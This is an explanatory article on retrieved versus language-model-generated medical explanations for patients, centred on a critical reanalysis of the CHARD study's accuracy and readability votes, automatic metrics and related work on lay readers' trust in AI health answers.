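# Retrieved and generated medical explanations for patients: factual errors and readability

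## What are retrieved and generated medical explanations?

A medical explanation for patients is a text for people without medical training about what a disease is, what causes it, or what a treatment does. A retrieved (or extractive) explanation is an existing passage that software finds and copies, as search engines have long done. A generated explanation is new text composed by a language model, as in a chatbot. In a 2022 experiment with a dataset called CHARD, people judged the retrieved text more accurate and the generated text more readable.

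A patient who asks what causes acromegaly, a disorder of growth hormone, could receive a retrieved explanation or a generated one. *A Question-Entailment Approach to Question Answering* (Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman, 2019) reprints an answer from the A.D.A.M. Medical Encyclopedia, a reference work on MedlinePlus, the US government's health website for the public: "It is caused when the pituitary gland makes too much growth hormone." The passage then describes the gland, which is pea-sized and at the base of the brain, and attributes the excess in most cases to a "noncancerous (benign) tumor". A language model might generate something friendlier, such as this invented example: "A small gland under your brain is making too much growth hormone, usually because a harmless lump has grown in it." This is easier to read and addresses the patient directly, but "harmless" is wrong because the tumor,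 though not cancerous, causes the disease, and surgeons often remove it.

Every word of a retrieved explanation is copied from an identifiable page, so a reader can look up the source, and the software cannot have added false words, though it may have cut true ones. The page itself may still be wrong, out of date, or about something other than what the patient asked. A generated explanation can have the same faults, but a model can address the patient's exact question at the length and in the vocabulary the patient wants. A good model may well be right nearly every time, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

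### CHiQA and MedQuAD

The quality of a copied answer depends on its source, so researchers on consumer health questions have often restricted their systems to a curated source, a collection of texts that qualified people have selected or reviewed. Much of this work comes from the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Demner-Fushman, Kilicoglu and colleagues (2015) reported in *Consumer Health Question Answering to Automatically Support NLM Customer Services* that the library received over 100,000 requests a year. About half concerned loans between libraries, but questions about health and drugs were the third-largest category. Staff either researched a reply by hand or drew on about 300 stock answers. According to the NLM's *CHRB Projects* page, a stock reply took about four minutes and a personalized one about ten.

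In 2012 the library's director, Donald Lindberg, launched a project to automate part of that work. The project produced CHiQA, the Consumer Health Information Question Answering system, which later became a public website. *Question-Driven Summarization of Answers to Consumer Health Questions* (Savery, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2020) describes CHiQA as indexing only pages from reliable organizations, such as MedlinePlus, the Mayo Clinic and the NIH institutes, and returning passages from them as answers. The National Library of Medicine tells users on its CHiQA page that it cannot respond to individual cases, offer second opinions or recommend a therapy.

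The same group's MedQuAD dataset also recurs in the literature. It contains 47,457 question-answer pairs that Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman collected from 12 sources, nearly all of them NIH websites. The A.D.A.M. encyclopedia supplied 17,348 pairs and MedlinePlus's drug pages 12,889. Smaller sources included the Genetic and Rare Diseases Information Center (5,394 pairs) and the National Cancer Institute (729 pairs from 116 articles). The pairs cover 37 types of question, 16 about diseases, 20 about drugs and one for everything else. The researchers generated the questions by writing patterns for each website that turned page titles and section headings into questions. For example, the "Causes" section of the acromegaly page became the answer to "What causes Acromegaly?"

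The version that most people can download is much smaller because the researchers removed the answers from three MedlinePlus subsets (the encyclopedia, the drug pages and the herbal supplement pages) to respect copyright, according to the notes in the public repository, *MedQuAD*. By their counts, this leaves 16,428 answered pairs, about a third of the total, and removes the answers from both subsets devoted to drugs. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) still uses the remainder, testing patient-facing models on a subset of 16,400 pairs. It describes the questions as written by NIH experts, but they were generated from patterns; the answers do come from expert-curated pages. *MedLM* (2024) reports that some answers are more than 4,000 words long, with the most relevant information usually near the start.

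### How a retrieval system finds a passage

Before anyone asks a question, a retrieval system needs an index, which is a lookup table that records which texts contain which terms. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman built a retrieval system on MedQuAD and indexed the questions but not the answers. They also attached synonyms to each question, so that a search for "wry neck" would find an entry headed "Torticollis", and a search for "cure" or "remedy" would find one about treatment.

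When a patient submits a query, the system looks for entries that share words with it. Under TF-IDF, a standard weighting, a shared word counts for more when it is rare across the collection, so "torticollis" counts for more than "treatment". Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman added the scores from two similar weightings and kept the 100 highest-scoring entries.

Shared words are a crude test, so a second program then checked each candidate for what the researchers call question entailment. One question entails another if anything that correctly answers the second also answers the first, at least in part. A 75-year-old's rambling message about decades of ringing in the ears entails "What is the latest research on Tinnitus?", because anything that answers the short question answers the long one too. The program discarded candidates that failed the test and ranked the rest by a combined score:

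$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{search score}}{\text{highest search score}} + 0.5 \times \frac{\text{entailment score}}{\text{highest entailment score}}$$

The last step is to decide how much of the selected text to show the patient. As of 2020, CHiQA showed the first three sentences.

Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman tested their system on real questions that the public had sent to the NLM, taken from a 2017 competition called TREC LiveQA, and a medical doctor rated the answers. The first answer returned was correct for 25% of the questions and both correct and complete for 11.5%. That beat the competition's best average score by about 30%. For 54% of the questions, at least one of the top ten answers was correct. The bad answers were all genuine text from trusted websites, but the assessors noticed that many had the right type and the wrong subject, such as a passage about treatment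 for a different disease. They also found the system weaker on drugs, which made up half of the test questions but were the specialty of only two of the 12 sources.

Those figures date from 2019, and retrieval has improved since. *Medical Dialogue* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that converse with patients, describes the move from matching terms to matching vectors. A vector is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text in its context, so "heart attack" can match "myocardial infarction" though they share no words. According to the survey, retrieved responses may still not exactly match what the patient asked, which poses serious safety risks.

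### How a language model writes an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given everything so far, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats. If $x$ is the patient's question and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the tokens of the answer, then the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

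$$p(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

After "acromegaly results from too much growth", a decent model gives "hormone" a probability close to 1. It learned this in pretraining, when developers run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples of one task, such as a few thousand medical questions with good answers. Many medical systems from around 2020 were fine-tuned sequence-to-sequence models such as BART and T5, which take one text as input and produce another. With larger models, developers can often skip fine-tuning and describe the task in a prompt, the instructions given to the model with the question.

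No step in this procedure checks whether the sentence is true. True statements about acromegaly become probable because they are common in the training text, but a false statement that resembles them can become probable too.

The term "generated" covers three arrangements, which differ in what, if anything, the model receives besides the question. In closed-book generation, the model receives only the question and answers from what it learned in training. There is no supplied document to check the answer against, so a checker has to search the medical literature to find errors.

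A model can also receive a source text and rewrite it, typically to make it shorter or plainer. Now a checker can lay the two texts side by side. The typical faults are distortions, like "harmless" for "benign", along with additions and cuts, and any mistake in the source is likely to pass straight through. People rewrite differently from one another too. Savery and colleagues had two experts summarize 552 passages from reliable health websites, once by copying chunks and once in their own words. The copied summaries averaged 133 tokens and the rewritten ones 83. On ROUGE-2, a measure of how many two-word sequences two texts share, the experts' copied summaries scored 0.82 against each other and their rewritten ones only 0.28. With such variety among experts who worked from the same page, counting shared words is a poor way to tell a good rewrite from a bad one. (The experts also found that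 the copied text was often clear enough to leave alone.)

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines the two methods. A retrieval system finds passages, the software adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. Shi and colleagues present RAG as a remedy for models whose training data is limited or out of date. Errors can arise in retrieval or generation. The retriever may return a passage about the wrong disease, which the model then summarizes accurately, or it may return the right passage and the model may misinterpret it or use what it learned in training instead. A reader who sees only the final text cannot easily tell which has happened.

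The NLM's researchers now work on generated answers. In *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues report that language models have made significant progress on biomedical questions and lay summaries, but they still list hallucination among the key challenges.

### Accuracy, faithfulness and omission

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when the source dates the approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and it may happen to be true. Other writers use the word for any fluent but false statement, whether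 or not there was a source, so it helps to check whether a reported hallucination was false or only unsupported.

Medical accuracy and faithfulness are separate standards. A statement is medically accurate if it is true of the disease or drug, while a text is faithful if it contains only what its source supports, whether or not the source is right. The two usually go together, but advice on peanuts shows how a text can meet one standard and fail the other. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended that children at high risk of allergy get no peanuts until the age of three. By 2017 US guidelines recommended nearly the opposite for infants with severe eczema or egg allergy: peanut-containing food as early as four to six months, after a medical assessment. A system that copies a page from 2003 word for word is faithful, but it gives parents advice that doctors have since reversed.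 If a model rewrites the same page and substitutes the newer advice without saying so, its text is accurate but unfaithful. Curation helps only while someone keeps the source up to date, and a downloaded dataset like MedQuAD does not change after it is collected.

Neither standard catches errors of omission, where every sentence in an answer is true and supported but something the patient needed is missing. For example, the first three sentences of MedQuAD's answer on treating acromegaly cover surgery, tumors that are too large to remove completely, and radiation for people whom surgery does not help. If CHiQA's three-sentence rule were applied to this answer, the patient would not learn that some people take medicines instead of having surgery, or that doctors recommend a check every year afterwards. Both facts come later in the same short paragraph.

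Readability is how easy a text is to read, as measured by people's ratings or by a formula. Demner-Fushman and colleagues pointed out that the usual formulas depend mainly on the length of words and sentences. Comprehension is what readers understood, and measuring it requires testing them.

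## Which did people judge more accurate and more readable in a direct comparison?

In *CHARD* (Feng, Khetan and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers compared pairs of explanations on the same health topic, one copied from Google and one written by a language model. They chose the copied text as more medically accurate in 73% of their votes and the generated text as more readable in 62%.

The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University and Accenture Labs, mainly wanted to know whether a language model could store medical knowledge and reason from it without looking anything up. They included Google only as a baseline, a simpler method for the models to beat. They put most of their effort into the models and very little into making the retrieved text presentable, which limits what the readability result can tell us.

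### The task and the dataset

CHARD stands for Clinical Health-Aware Reasoning across Dimensions. Each item is the beginning of a sentence, such as "A person with gout has a lose weight prevention because", and the task is to finish it with an explanation. A crowdworker finished this one by writing that weight loss lowers uric acid and makes gout attacks less likely. The English is awkward because the researchers used lists to fill in a fixed template with a condition, a dimension and an attribute. The three dimensions are risk factors, treatments and preventions, and an attribute is a specific example of one, such as smoking as a risk factor for asthma.

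The 52 conditions range from migraine and acne to Paget–Schroetter syndrome, a rare clot in a deep vein of the arm. Feng and colleagues chose them partly by how much people discuss them online, using measures such as the number of active users in Reddit forums. They searched the Mayo Clinic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), WebMD and Healthline for the attributes. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then wrote one explanation for each item. The researchers encouraged them to consult the same four websites. The workers had passed qualification tests and had good records on similar tasks, and the researchers checked a large part of their output. The study's "human-written" explanations therefore came from crowdworkers rather than doctors, and the workers probably had a health website open as they wrote.

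The final dataset had 937 examples, averaging 36 words: 457 on risk factors, 297 on treatments and 183 on prevention. The researchers used 655 for training, 141 for choosing between versions of the models (the validation set) and 141 for the final test.

They also split the test set in two. In 70 items, the condition had appeared in the fine-tuning data but with different attributes. The other 71 items tested whether the models could generalize to conditions left out of that data, but they covered only four conditions, including depression and rheumatoid arthritis. A model pretrained on a large amount of web text had surely come across depression before.

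### The retrieved texts

For each test item, the researchers manually searched Google for the condition, dimension and attribute, as in "asthma risk factor smoking". If Google showed a featured snippet, a passage copied from one web page and displayed above the search results, they used that. Otherwise, they used the text below the first link. If a snippet was a list or table, they joined its items into one piece of text. They then added the text to the beginning of the template.

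The pages came from a search of the open web. No librarian or doctor had chosen them, although some were from reputable medical sites. Google says its automated systems pick featured snippets from ordinary search listings. Its current policies bar snippets that contradict well-established expert consensus on medical topics, but don't apply to the ordinary listings, which supplied the fallback text.

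The text below a link also has a different purpose, which is to preview the page, according to Google's *Control your snippets in search results*. Software assembles it from the page's content, or sometimes from a description supplied by the site's owner, and cuts it to fit the screen. Google advises owners to treat that description as a pitch to the reader. These previews aren't designed to answer a medical question completely. In CHARD's examples, two of the retrieved texts on depression stop mid-sentence, and one of these includes the citation count of a scientific article.

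### The models and back-translation

The generated texts came from two sequence-to-sequence models, BART and T5. BART's pretraining consisted of repairing deliberately corrupted text, and T5's training covered a mixture of tasks. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of each. The models generated text closed-book, meaning without any source text.

The largest model, T5-large, has 770 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by today's standards. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to summarize hospital notes. That model has about 90 times as many parameters as T5-large and is itself well behind the best current models. Even in 2022, Feng and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-3 and PaLM might do better, and wrote that their own models were "not nearly ready for real-world use".

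The researchers had only 655 examples, so they enlarged the training set by back-translation. Software translated each explanation into French and back into English, which usually produced a paraphrase. A setting called temperature controlled how far the wording could stray from the original. One explanation was that oily or irritating personal care products clog the pores and cause acne. At a temperature of 0.5, it came back as nearly the same advice in different words. At 0.9, it became a warning about "disinfectant products freezing your pores". Also at 0.9, a sentence about stress and multiple sclerosis became a statement about mourning problems at a hospital in Vancouver.

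The researchers tried training sets from two to ten times the original size. Performance on the validation examples generally rose until the set was two or three times its original size, then declined. T5-large did best with one paraphrase of each example at a temperature of 0.6, or about 1,310 examples in all. Both BART models did best with paraphrases at 0.9, even though that setting produced the nonsense. The researchers suggest that BART may make better use of noisy data because it was trained on corrupted text. Back-translation could only teach the models new ways to phrase an explanation, not medical facts that the original 655 examples lacked.

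### What the crowdworkers preferred

T5-large had the best automatic scores overall, and the researchers also judged its output best when they read it, so it was the only model they put through human evaluation. For each of the 141 test items, two crowdworkers saw a pair of explanations in random order and chose which was more medically accurate (more clinically correct for that condition and attribute), which was more informative (more complete, with enough detail about why), and which was more readable. They could also answer that the two were indistinguishable. The researchers used this procedure for three pairings, comparing the two methods with each other and each method with the crowd-written text.

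| Comparison | Aspect | First text better | Second text better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved vs. T5-large | Medical accuracy | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Retrieved vs. T5-large | Informativeness | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Retrieved vs. T5-large | Readability | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Retrieved vs. human-written | Medical accuracy | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Retrieved vs. human-written | Informativeness | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
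| Retrieved vs. human-written | Readability | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Human-written vs. T5-large | Medical accuracy | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Human-written vs. T5-large | Informativeness | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Human-written vs. T5-large | Readability | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

The figures are shares of all the votes, pooled over the three dimensions. They measure preferences, so 0.73 doesn't mean that 73% of the retrieved texts were correct. Both texts in a pair could be correct, or both wrong.

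On accuracy, the retrieved text beat T5-large by almost three to one and came close to the human-written text. I suspect that is partly because the human-written and retrieved texts often came from the same websites.

The crowdworker's explanation of age as a risk factor in ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, is identical word for word to Google's. Both state that about 80% of people with the disease first develop symptoms before 30. On drugs for hyperhidrosis (excessive sweating), both list the same four medicines in the same order. The human-written text was partly retrieved text that a person had tidied up.

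The votes on accuracy and informativeness are almost the same in all three pairings. Perhaps the more accurate text was nearly always the more informative one, but the crowdworkers may also have taken detail as a sign of accuracy. That would have favored the retrieved texts, which were the longest.

Longer texts, by contrast, were probably at a disadvantage on readability, because the researchers defined it as fluency together with brevity. The retrieved texts averaged 52.8 words, the human-written ones 35.0 and T5-large's 22.2. These counts appear to include the template's opening of about ten words, which would leave about a dozen for T5-large's own explanations. Their brevity may be why the model narrowly beat the human writers on readability, 49% to 41%. Feng and colleagues noted that the human explanations were typically longer and gave the exact reason for a link. For example, the crowdworker's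 text on Alzheimer's disease described how activity might preserve nerve cells, while T5-large's text listed walking, jogging, swimming and games.

The template put the retrieved text at a further disadvantage. In the examples in the paper's appendix, the retrieved texts still contain the template's unedited alternatives, "a/an" and "because/since/as". The explanation in one, on exercise for rheumatoid arthritis, starts "because/since/as but exercise is one of the key treatments". The generated and human-written texts there have a single article and a single "because", except that the human-written one on exercise also keeps "a/an". The examples in the main text are tidier, but if the crowdworkers saw the appendix versions, they were comparing a finished sentence with an obviously broken one. This makes the readability result weak evidence about copied text in general, since a patient would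 normally see the passage on the original web page, without the template or the errors it introduced.

### Why the automatic scores favored the models

Before the human evaluation, the researchers used automatic measures to compare every text with the crowd-written explanation for the same item. All four models beat retrieval on most of these measures.

| Measure | What it rewards | Retrieved | T5-large |
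|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | Shared two-word sequences | 28.18 | 37.74 |
| CIDEr | Shared phrases, with more weight on rare ones | 2.36 | 9.03 |
| BERTScore | Words with similar meanings in context | 39.54 | 59.00 |
| METEOR | Shared words, with more weight on covering the human text | 24.40 | 22.10 |

These measures score how closely a text resembles one crowdworker's text and don't check medical facts. The fine-tuned models were trained on hundreds of examples of the crowdworkers' writing, and the researchers used ROUGE-2 on the validation set to decide when to stop training each model. Google's passages were not adapted to the crowdworkers' writing or to ROUGE-2.

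The template itself accounts for much of the resemblance. Take diet as a risk factor for rheumatoid arthritis. The crowdworker wrote that unhealthy food choices can increase inflammation, T5-large's text blamed a high-fat diet, and the retrieved text reported a study linking carbohydrates to the disease. After the word "because", neither of the other texts shares a single two-word sequence with the crowdworker's. But all three start with almost the same ten words. In its usual form, ROUGE-2 is

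$$\text{ROUGE-2} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared two-word sequences}}{\text{sequences in the human text} + \text{sequences in the other text}}$$

The human text has 17 two-word sequences and T5-large's has 25. They share nine, all from the opening, which gives 18/42, or 0.43. The retrieved text has 33 sequences if it keeps the template's alternatives, as in the appendix. "A/an" and "because/since/as" add words and break up one match, so it shares only eight with the human text, which gives 16/50, or 0.32. T5-large scores 11 points higher on a 100-point scale, though its explanation shares no two-word sequence with the human's. The gap between the two averages in the paper is just under ten points. One example can't show how much of that average gap comes from the template, but it shows that a gap of this size can arise with no difference in medical content.

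Length also matters here because extra words increase the denominator. A long passage therefore loses points for any detail the crowdworker left out, even if it is true and useful. METEOR gives more weight to how much of the human text a passage covers and less to what else it contains, and it is the only measure in the table on which retrieval comes out ahead.

The same problem affects the test of generalization. T5-large scored slightly higher on the four unseen conditions than on the familiar ones (38.35 against 37.04 on ROUGE-2), which Feng and colleagues took as a sign of decent generalization. They also pointed out that some explanations, such as why sleep helps, barely change between conditions. CIDEr, which gives more weight to rare phrases, fell from 10.31 to 7.59 on the unseen conditions, which suggests that the model did worse on disease-specific wording.

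Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, found a similar pattern in six fine-tuned systems from CHARD's era that summarized the evidence from medical studies. Five raters made 452 pairwise comparisons of the summaries. They ranked the system with the second-highest ROUGE score last and the one with the fifth-highest first. The systems had also learned stock phrases from their training data, and some seven-word sequences appeared in up to 70% of a system's summaries.

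Automatic scores are still flawed when larger models write the text. Dua and colleagues compared model-written summaries of 200 hospital stays with the doctors' own. A version of ROUGE tracked the summaries' agreement on facts missing from the notes given to the model more closely than their agreement on facts the notes supported. For CHARD, then, the human votes are better evidence about accuracy than the automatic scores, even though the voters were not clinicians.

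### What the result implies for curated sources

CHARD compared a small closed-book model with Google results from 2022. It did not test a curated source such as a national health library, and it is hard to say which way curation would have moved the result. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman found that restricting answers to reliable sources can substantially improve medical question answering. With a curated source, the crowdworkers would also not have had to read truncated search previews. But a small collection may have nothing on a narrow topic. One CHARD item asks why fixing improper posture helps prevent costochondritis, an inflammation of the cartilage that joins the ribs to the breastbone, and even Google returned only a list of painkillers. A health library might have a better page on costochondritis that still doesn't mention posture.

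The searches were also easier than real ones, because the researchers already knew the condition, the dimension and the attribute, and typed all three. Real patients often don't know which condition they have, or they ask their question in the middle of a long message. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman's system returned a correct first answer to only a quarter of such questions, even though it used trusted sources.

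The template also assumes that the link to be explained exists. For "A person with thyroid cancer has a chemotherapy treatment because", T5-large's text was that chemotherapy destroys the cells that cause the cancer. According to the retrieved text, chemotherapy is seldom helpful for most types of thyroid cancer and usually not needed. This answer is much more useful to a patient, but it makes no sense after "because". A system that answers from a curated source would often need to correct a patient's assumption in this way, and CHARD had no separate measure of whether a text did so.

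The researchers also didn't test a model that writes from retrieved passages, though they proposed this as a next step. Google now routinely uses such a model in its search results. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025. Featured snippets appeared on about a third of the result pages, while AI Overviews, which are summaries that a language model generates from several web pages, appeared on 84%. The snippets came from shopping and business sites significantly more often than the ordinary links did, so they still weren't a curated source. When a snippet and an AI Overview appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other about a third of the time, most often over a number such as an age or duration.

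## How much can pairwise human judgements show?

CHARD's votes leave little doubt that the crowdworkers thought the copied text was more accurate than the generated text. It is much harder to tell from a count of preferences whether the copied text really was more accurate, or how often either text was wrong.

### How a pairwise comparison works

CHARD's design is typical of the method. The random order guards against judges who favor whichever text comes first, and researchers also try to hide which system produced which text. Separate questions let judges prefer one text for readability and the other for accuracy, and the "no difference" option means they don't have to invent a preference. The researchers then divide each system's votes by the total to get its win share.

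Some papers drop ties before calculating each side's share of the judgements. This would barely change CHARD's accuracy result, raising the retrieved text's share from 73% to 74%. On readability, T5-large's share against the human writers would rise from a plurality of 49% to a majority of 54%.

The best argument for pairwise judgements is that relative judgements are easier than absolute ones. Someone who can't decide whether a paragraph about gout deserves three or four out of five may still see that it explains more than the paragraph beside it. Judges also don't need to share a scale, since a strict judge and a generous one can prefer the same text. Ratings can also bunch at the top of a scale. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), ten laypeople rated answers from three chatbots on a scale of 1 to 5, and all three chatbots got similarly high marks.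 Asking the raters to choose between the chatbots' answers might have revealed a difference.

Pairwise votes are also cheap. Feng and colleagues paid 20 cents for a task of about a minute, so the 846 tasks in their three pairings would have cost about $169 before bonuses and fees. The method suits short texts like theirs best. In *Ranking Generated Answers*, Heineking, Probst and colleagues (2024) point out that longer answers take more time to process and lead to low agreement between judges who must choose between two.

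### How precise are CHARD's win shares?

Feng and colleagues gave no margins of error, but their published shares are enough to calculate them. For a win share $p$ from $n$ independent votes, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With two judges for each of 141 items, there are 282 votes, and a share of 0.73 has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. This assumes the votes are independent, which is optimistic because both judges of an item read the same texts. If the second vote always matched the first, there would be only 141 independent observations and the margin would be about 7 points. The range would then be 66% to 80%, so chance would still not be a plausible explanation for the retrieved text's lead on accuracy.

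The votes don't establish that T5-large's explanations were more readable than the human writers', or that the human writers' were more accurate than Google's. T5-large led the human writers on readability by 8 points (49% to 41%), but the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points even if every vote is independent. The human writers' 8-point lead over Google on accuracy is no more conclusive.

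The true uncertainty could be even larger. About half of the items cover only four conditions, so a model that knew little about depression could lose a whole group of votes at once. The number of voters is also unclear. The paper's main text describes two annotators who each evaluated all 141 examples, while the appendix reports only that two annotators evaluated each example. If the same two people judged every item in a comparison, adding items would give a more precise estimate of their preferences but no information about anyone else's.

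### Do the votes fit on one scale?

CHARD compared three kinds of text in all three possible pairings, which allows a test of whether the votes are consistent with one another. The test uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking. Chess ratings rest on the same idea. Each competitor $i$ has a strength $\theta_i$, and only the difference between two strengths matters:

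$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \theta_i-\theta_j$$

The left side of the second equation is the log-odds of winning. Log-odds add along a chain of comparisons, so the odds multiply. For example, we can take the odds that the human-written text beats the retrieved text and multiply them by the odds that the retrieved text beats T5-large. The product is the predicted odds that the human-written text beats T5-large.

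The following test is not part of Feng and colleagues' analysis, and it ignores ties. On accuracy, the human-written text beat the retrieved text by 53 to 45 (odds of 1.18), and the retrieved text beat T5-large by 73 to 25 (odds of 2.92). Multiplying these odds gives 3.44, which predicts that the human-written text would beat T5-large in 3.44/(1 + 3.44), or 77%, of comparisons. The actual share was 75%.

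| Aspect | Odds, human over retrieved | Odds, retrieved over T5-large | Human over T5-large, predicted | Human over T5-large, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | 1.18 | 2.92 | 77% | 75% |
| Informativeness | 1.18 | 2.81 | 77% | 74% |
| Readability | 3.14 | 0.56 | 64% | 46% |

The judgements of accuracy and informativeness fit well, but those of readability don't. Against Google's text, the human writers won 76% of the decided votes on readability and T5-large won 64%, so the human writers should have beaten the model comfortably, but they narrowly lost to it. Chance would produce a mismatch this large about once in 900 tries if all the votes were independent, and about once in 50 if only the items were independent.

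The cause may be the definition of readability, which counted both fluency and brevity. Next to a garbled or truncated search result, a text could win by being fluent. Between two fluent texts, the shorter one may have won, which would favor T5-large. Or different workers, with different tastes, may have judged the different pairings. Either way, we can't predict from T5-large's 62% against Google's texts how it would do against other texts.

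A good fit shows that the accuracy votes were consistent, but not that they were based on accuracy, since judges who always chose the more detailed text would also be consistent.

### Could crowdworkers judge medical accuracy?

The judges, like the workers who wrote the explanations, had passed qualification tests, and the researchers encouraged them to consult the same four health websites. The instructions also gave good and bad examples of each aspect. But a minute is little time to read two explanations and answer three questions about them, let alone look anything up. A worker who did search might also have found the page that Google had copied, and marked the copied text as correct because it matched. Heineking and colleagues warn that crowdworkers need extensive training and knowledge of the field for this kind of evaluation.

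When workers compared the retrieved text with T5-large's, they named a winner on medical accuracy in 98% of their votes, which is suspiciously often. Many of those pairs, such as two plausible accounts of how diet affects rheumatoid arthritis, must have been hard for a non-clinician to tell apart on accuracy. The form let workers say that two texts were hard to choose between, but it had no option for "I don't know enough to judge".

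The workers may have relied on detail instead, which would explain why the votes on accuracy and informativeness are almost identical. The individual votes would show how often a worker found one text more accurate and the other more informative. Many such split decisions could have canceled out in the totals, but this would have had to happen in all three pairings. The simpler explanation is that most workers gave the same answer to both questions. If so, the two sets of votes in CHARD amount to one result about accuracy and informativeness combined, and a specific, confident, false explanation could have scored well on both.

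Feng and colleagues also didn't report how often the two workers agreed. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when one option gets most of the votes, because two people who voted at random in CHARD's proportions of 73%, 25% and 2% would still agree about 60% of the time. A 73% share could come from workers who agreed on every item or from workers who disagreed on as many as 54% of items.

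Low agreement between judges would not by itself invalidate the result, because random votes from careless judges pull the shares toward an even split and so tend to hide a real difference. A mistake that judges share, such as treating length as a sign of accuracy, is more dangerous because it can create a difference while also raising agreement.

If the workers saw the leftover template wording and fragments of search listings, they may also have been able to tell which text was copied. Workers who recognized a Google result might have trusted it more, which would have inflated the retrieved text's lead on accuracy.

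There is some evidence that knowing an answer's source changes how experts rate it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked doctors to rate answers written by other doctors and by GPT-3, an early large language model. Three doctors who knew the sources rated the model's answers as significantly less accurate and complete, while six who didn't know found no significant difference. Some of the gap may come from differences between the two groups of doctors, but the result is still a good reason to hide the source properly.

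### Do lay readers notice medical errors in fluent text?

Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MedHalu* by giving GPT-3.5 health questions with correct answers and telling it to write plausible but wrong versions of those answers. The wrong answers contradicted known facts, contradicted themselves or failed to address the question. About a quarter of the answers in the full dataset contained no planted error.

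The researchers then recruited 30 laypeople and 30 people with a degree in medicine or health, all native English speakers in the UK. Each person had two hours to check 50 answers. The table gives the average of the share of flawed answers people caught and the share of sound answers they accepted. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Source of the questions | Laypeople | Medical experts |
|---|---|---|
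| Written by experts from health articles | 75% | 84% |
| Sent by the public to the National Library of Medicine | 54% | 58% |
| Asked by the public about drugs | 61% | 73% |

Laypeople did fairly well on short, simple questions such as "What are the symptoms of tonsillitis?" On the longer messages sent to the library, they did barely better than guessing, and the experts did only slightly better than they did. The experts reported relying on their own knowledge and on reference sites, including UpToDate and the UK National Health Service's website. The test was easier than real life in one respect, because participants knew they were looking for errors. But GPT-3.5's deliberate errors may not resemble the accidental errors of a current model.

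In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (NEJM AI, 2025), Shekar and colleagues used questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public. Four physicians graded GPT-3's answers to 150 of the questions and put 44% in a low-accuracy group. The researchers didn't mention errors to their participants. In one experiment, 96 members of the public read a random selection of answers without knowing who or what had written them. They judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers to be valid, compared with 95% of the high-accuracy answers and 81% of the HealthTap doctors' answers.

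Those figures are less alarming than they sound because "low accuracy" was a loose category, which included answers that one physician marked accurate and the other three marked "maybe". The doctors' answers were also an imperfect standard, since the six doctors who rated blind found them no more accurate overall than GPT-3's. The doctors' answers were hastily typed and full of abbreviations, and participants found them harder to understand than either group of AI answers. This last result is the most relevant to CHARD because it suggests that lay readers judge validity partly by how easily a text reads.

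The most recent of these tests used much better models. Afolabi and colleagues took 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice and collected answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five doctors rated the answers for accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, and ten laypeople rated how trustworthy, understandable and actionable they were. The doctors rated the models clearly differently and put ChatGPT-5 first on most measures, while the laypeople found all three about equally good. For ChatGPT-5, laypeople tended to find answers harder to understand when doctors rated them as more accurate and complete.

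The study was small, and the two groups answered different questions. The researchers also limited Claude's answers to 300 tokens, which may have lowered its completeness scores. Outright errors were rare, with doctors flagging invented facts in under 1% of their ratings for every model. So the study shows that laypeople missed differences in quality that doctors noticed, but not whether laypeople would miss a dangerous mistake.

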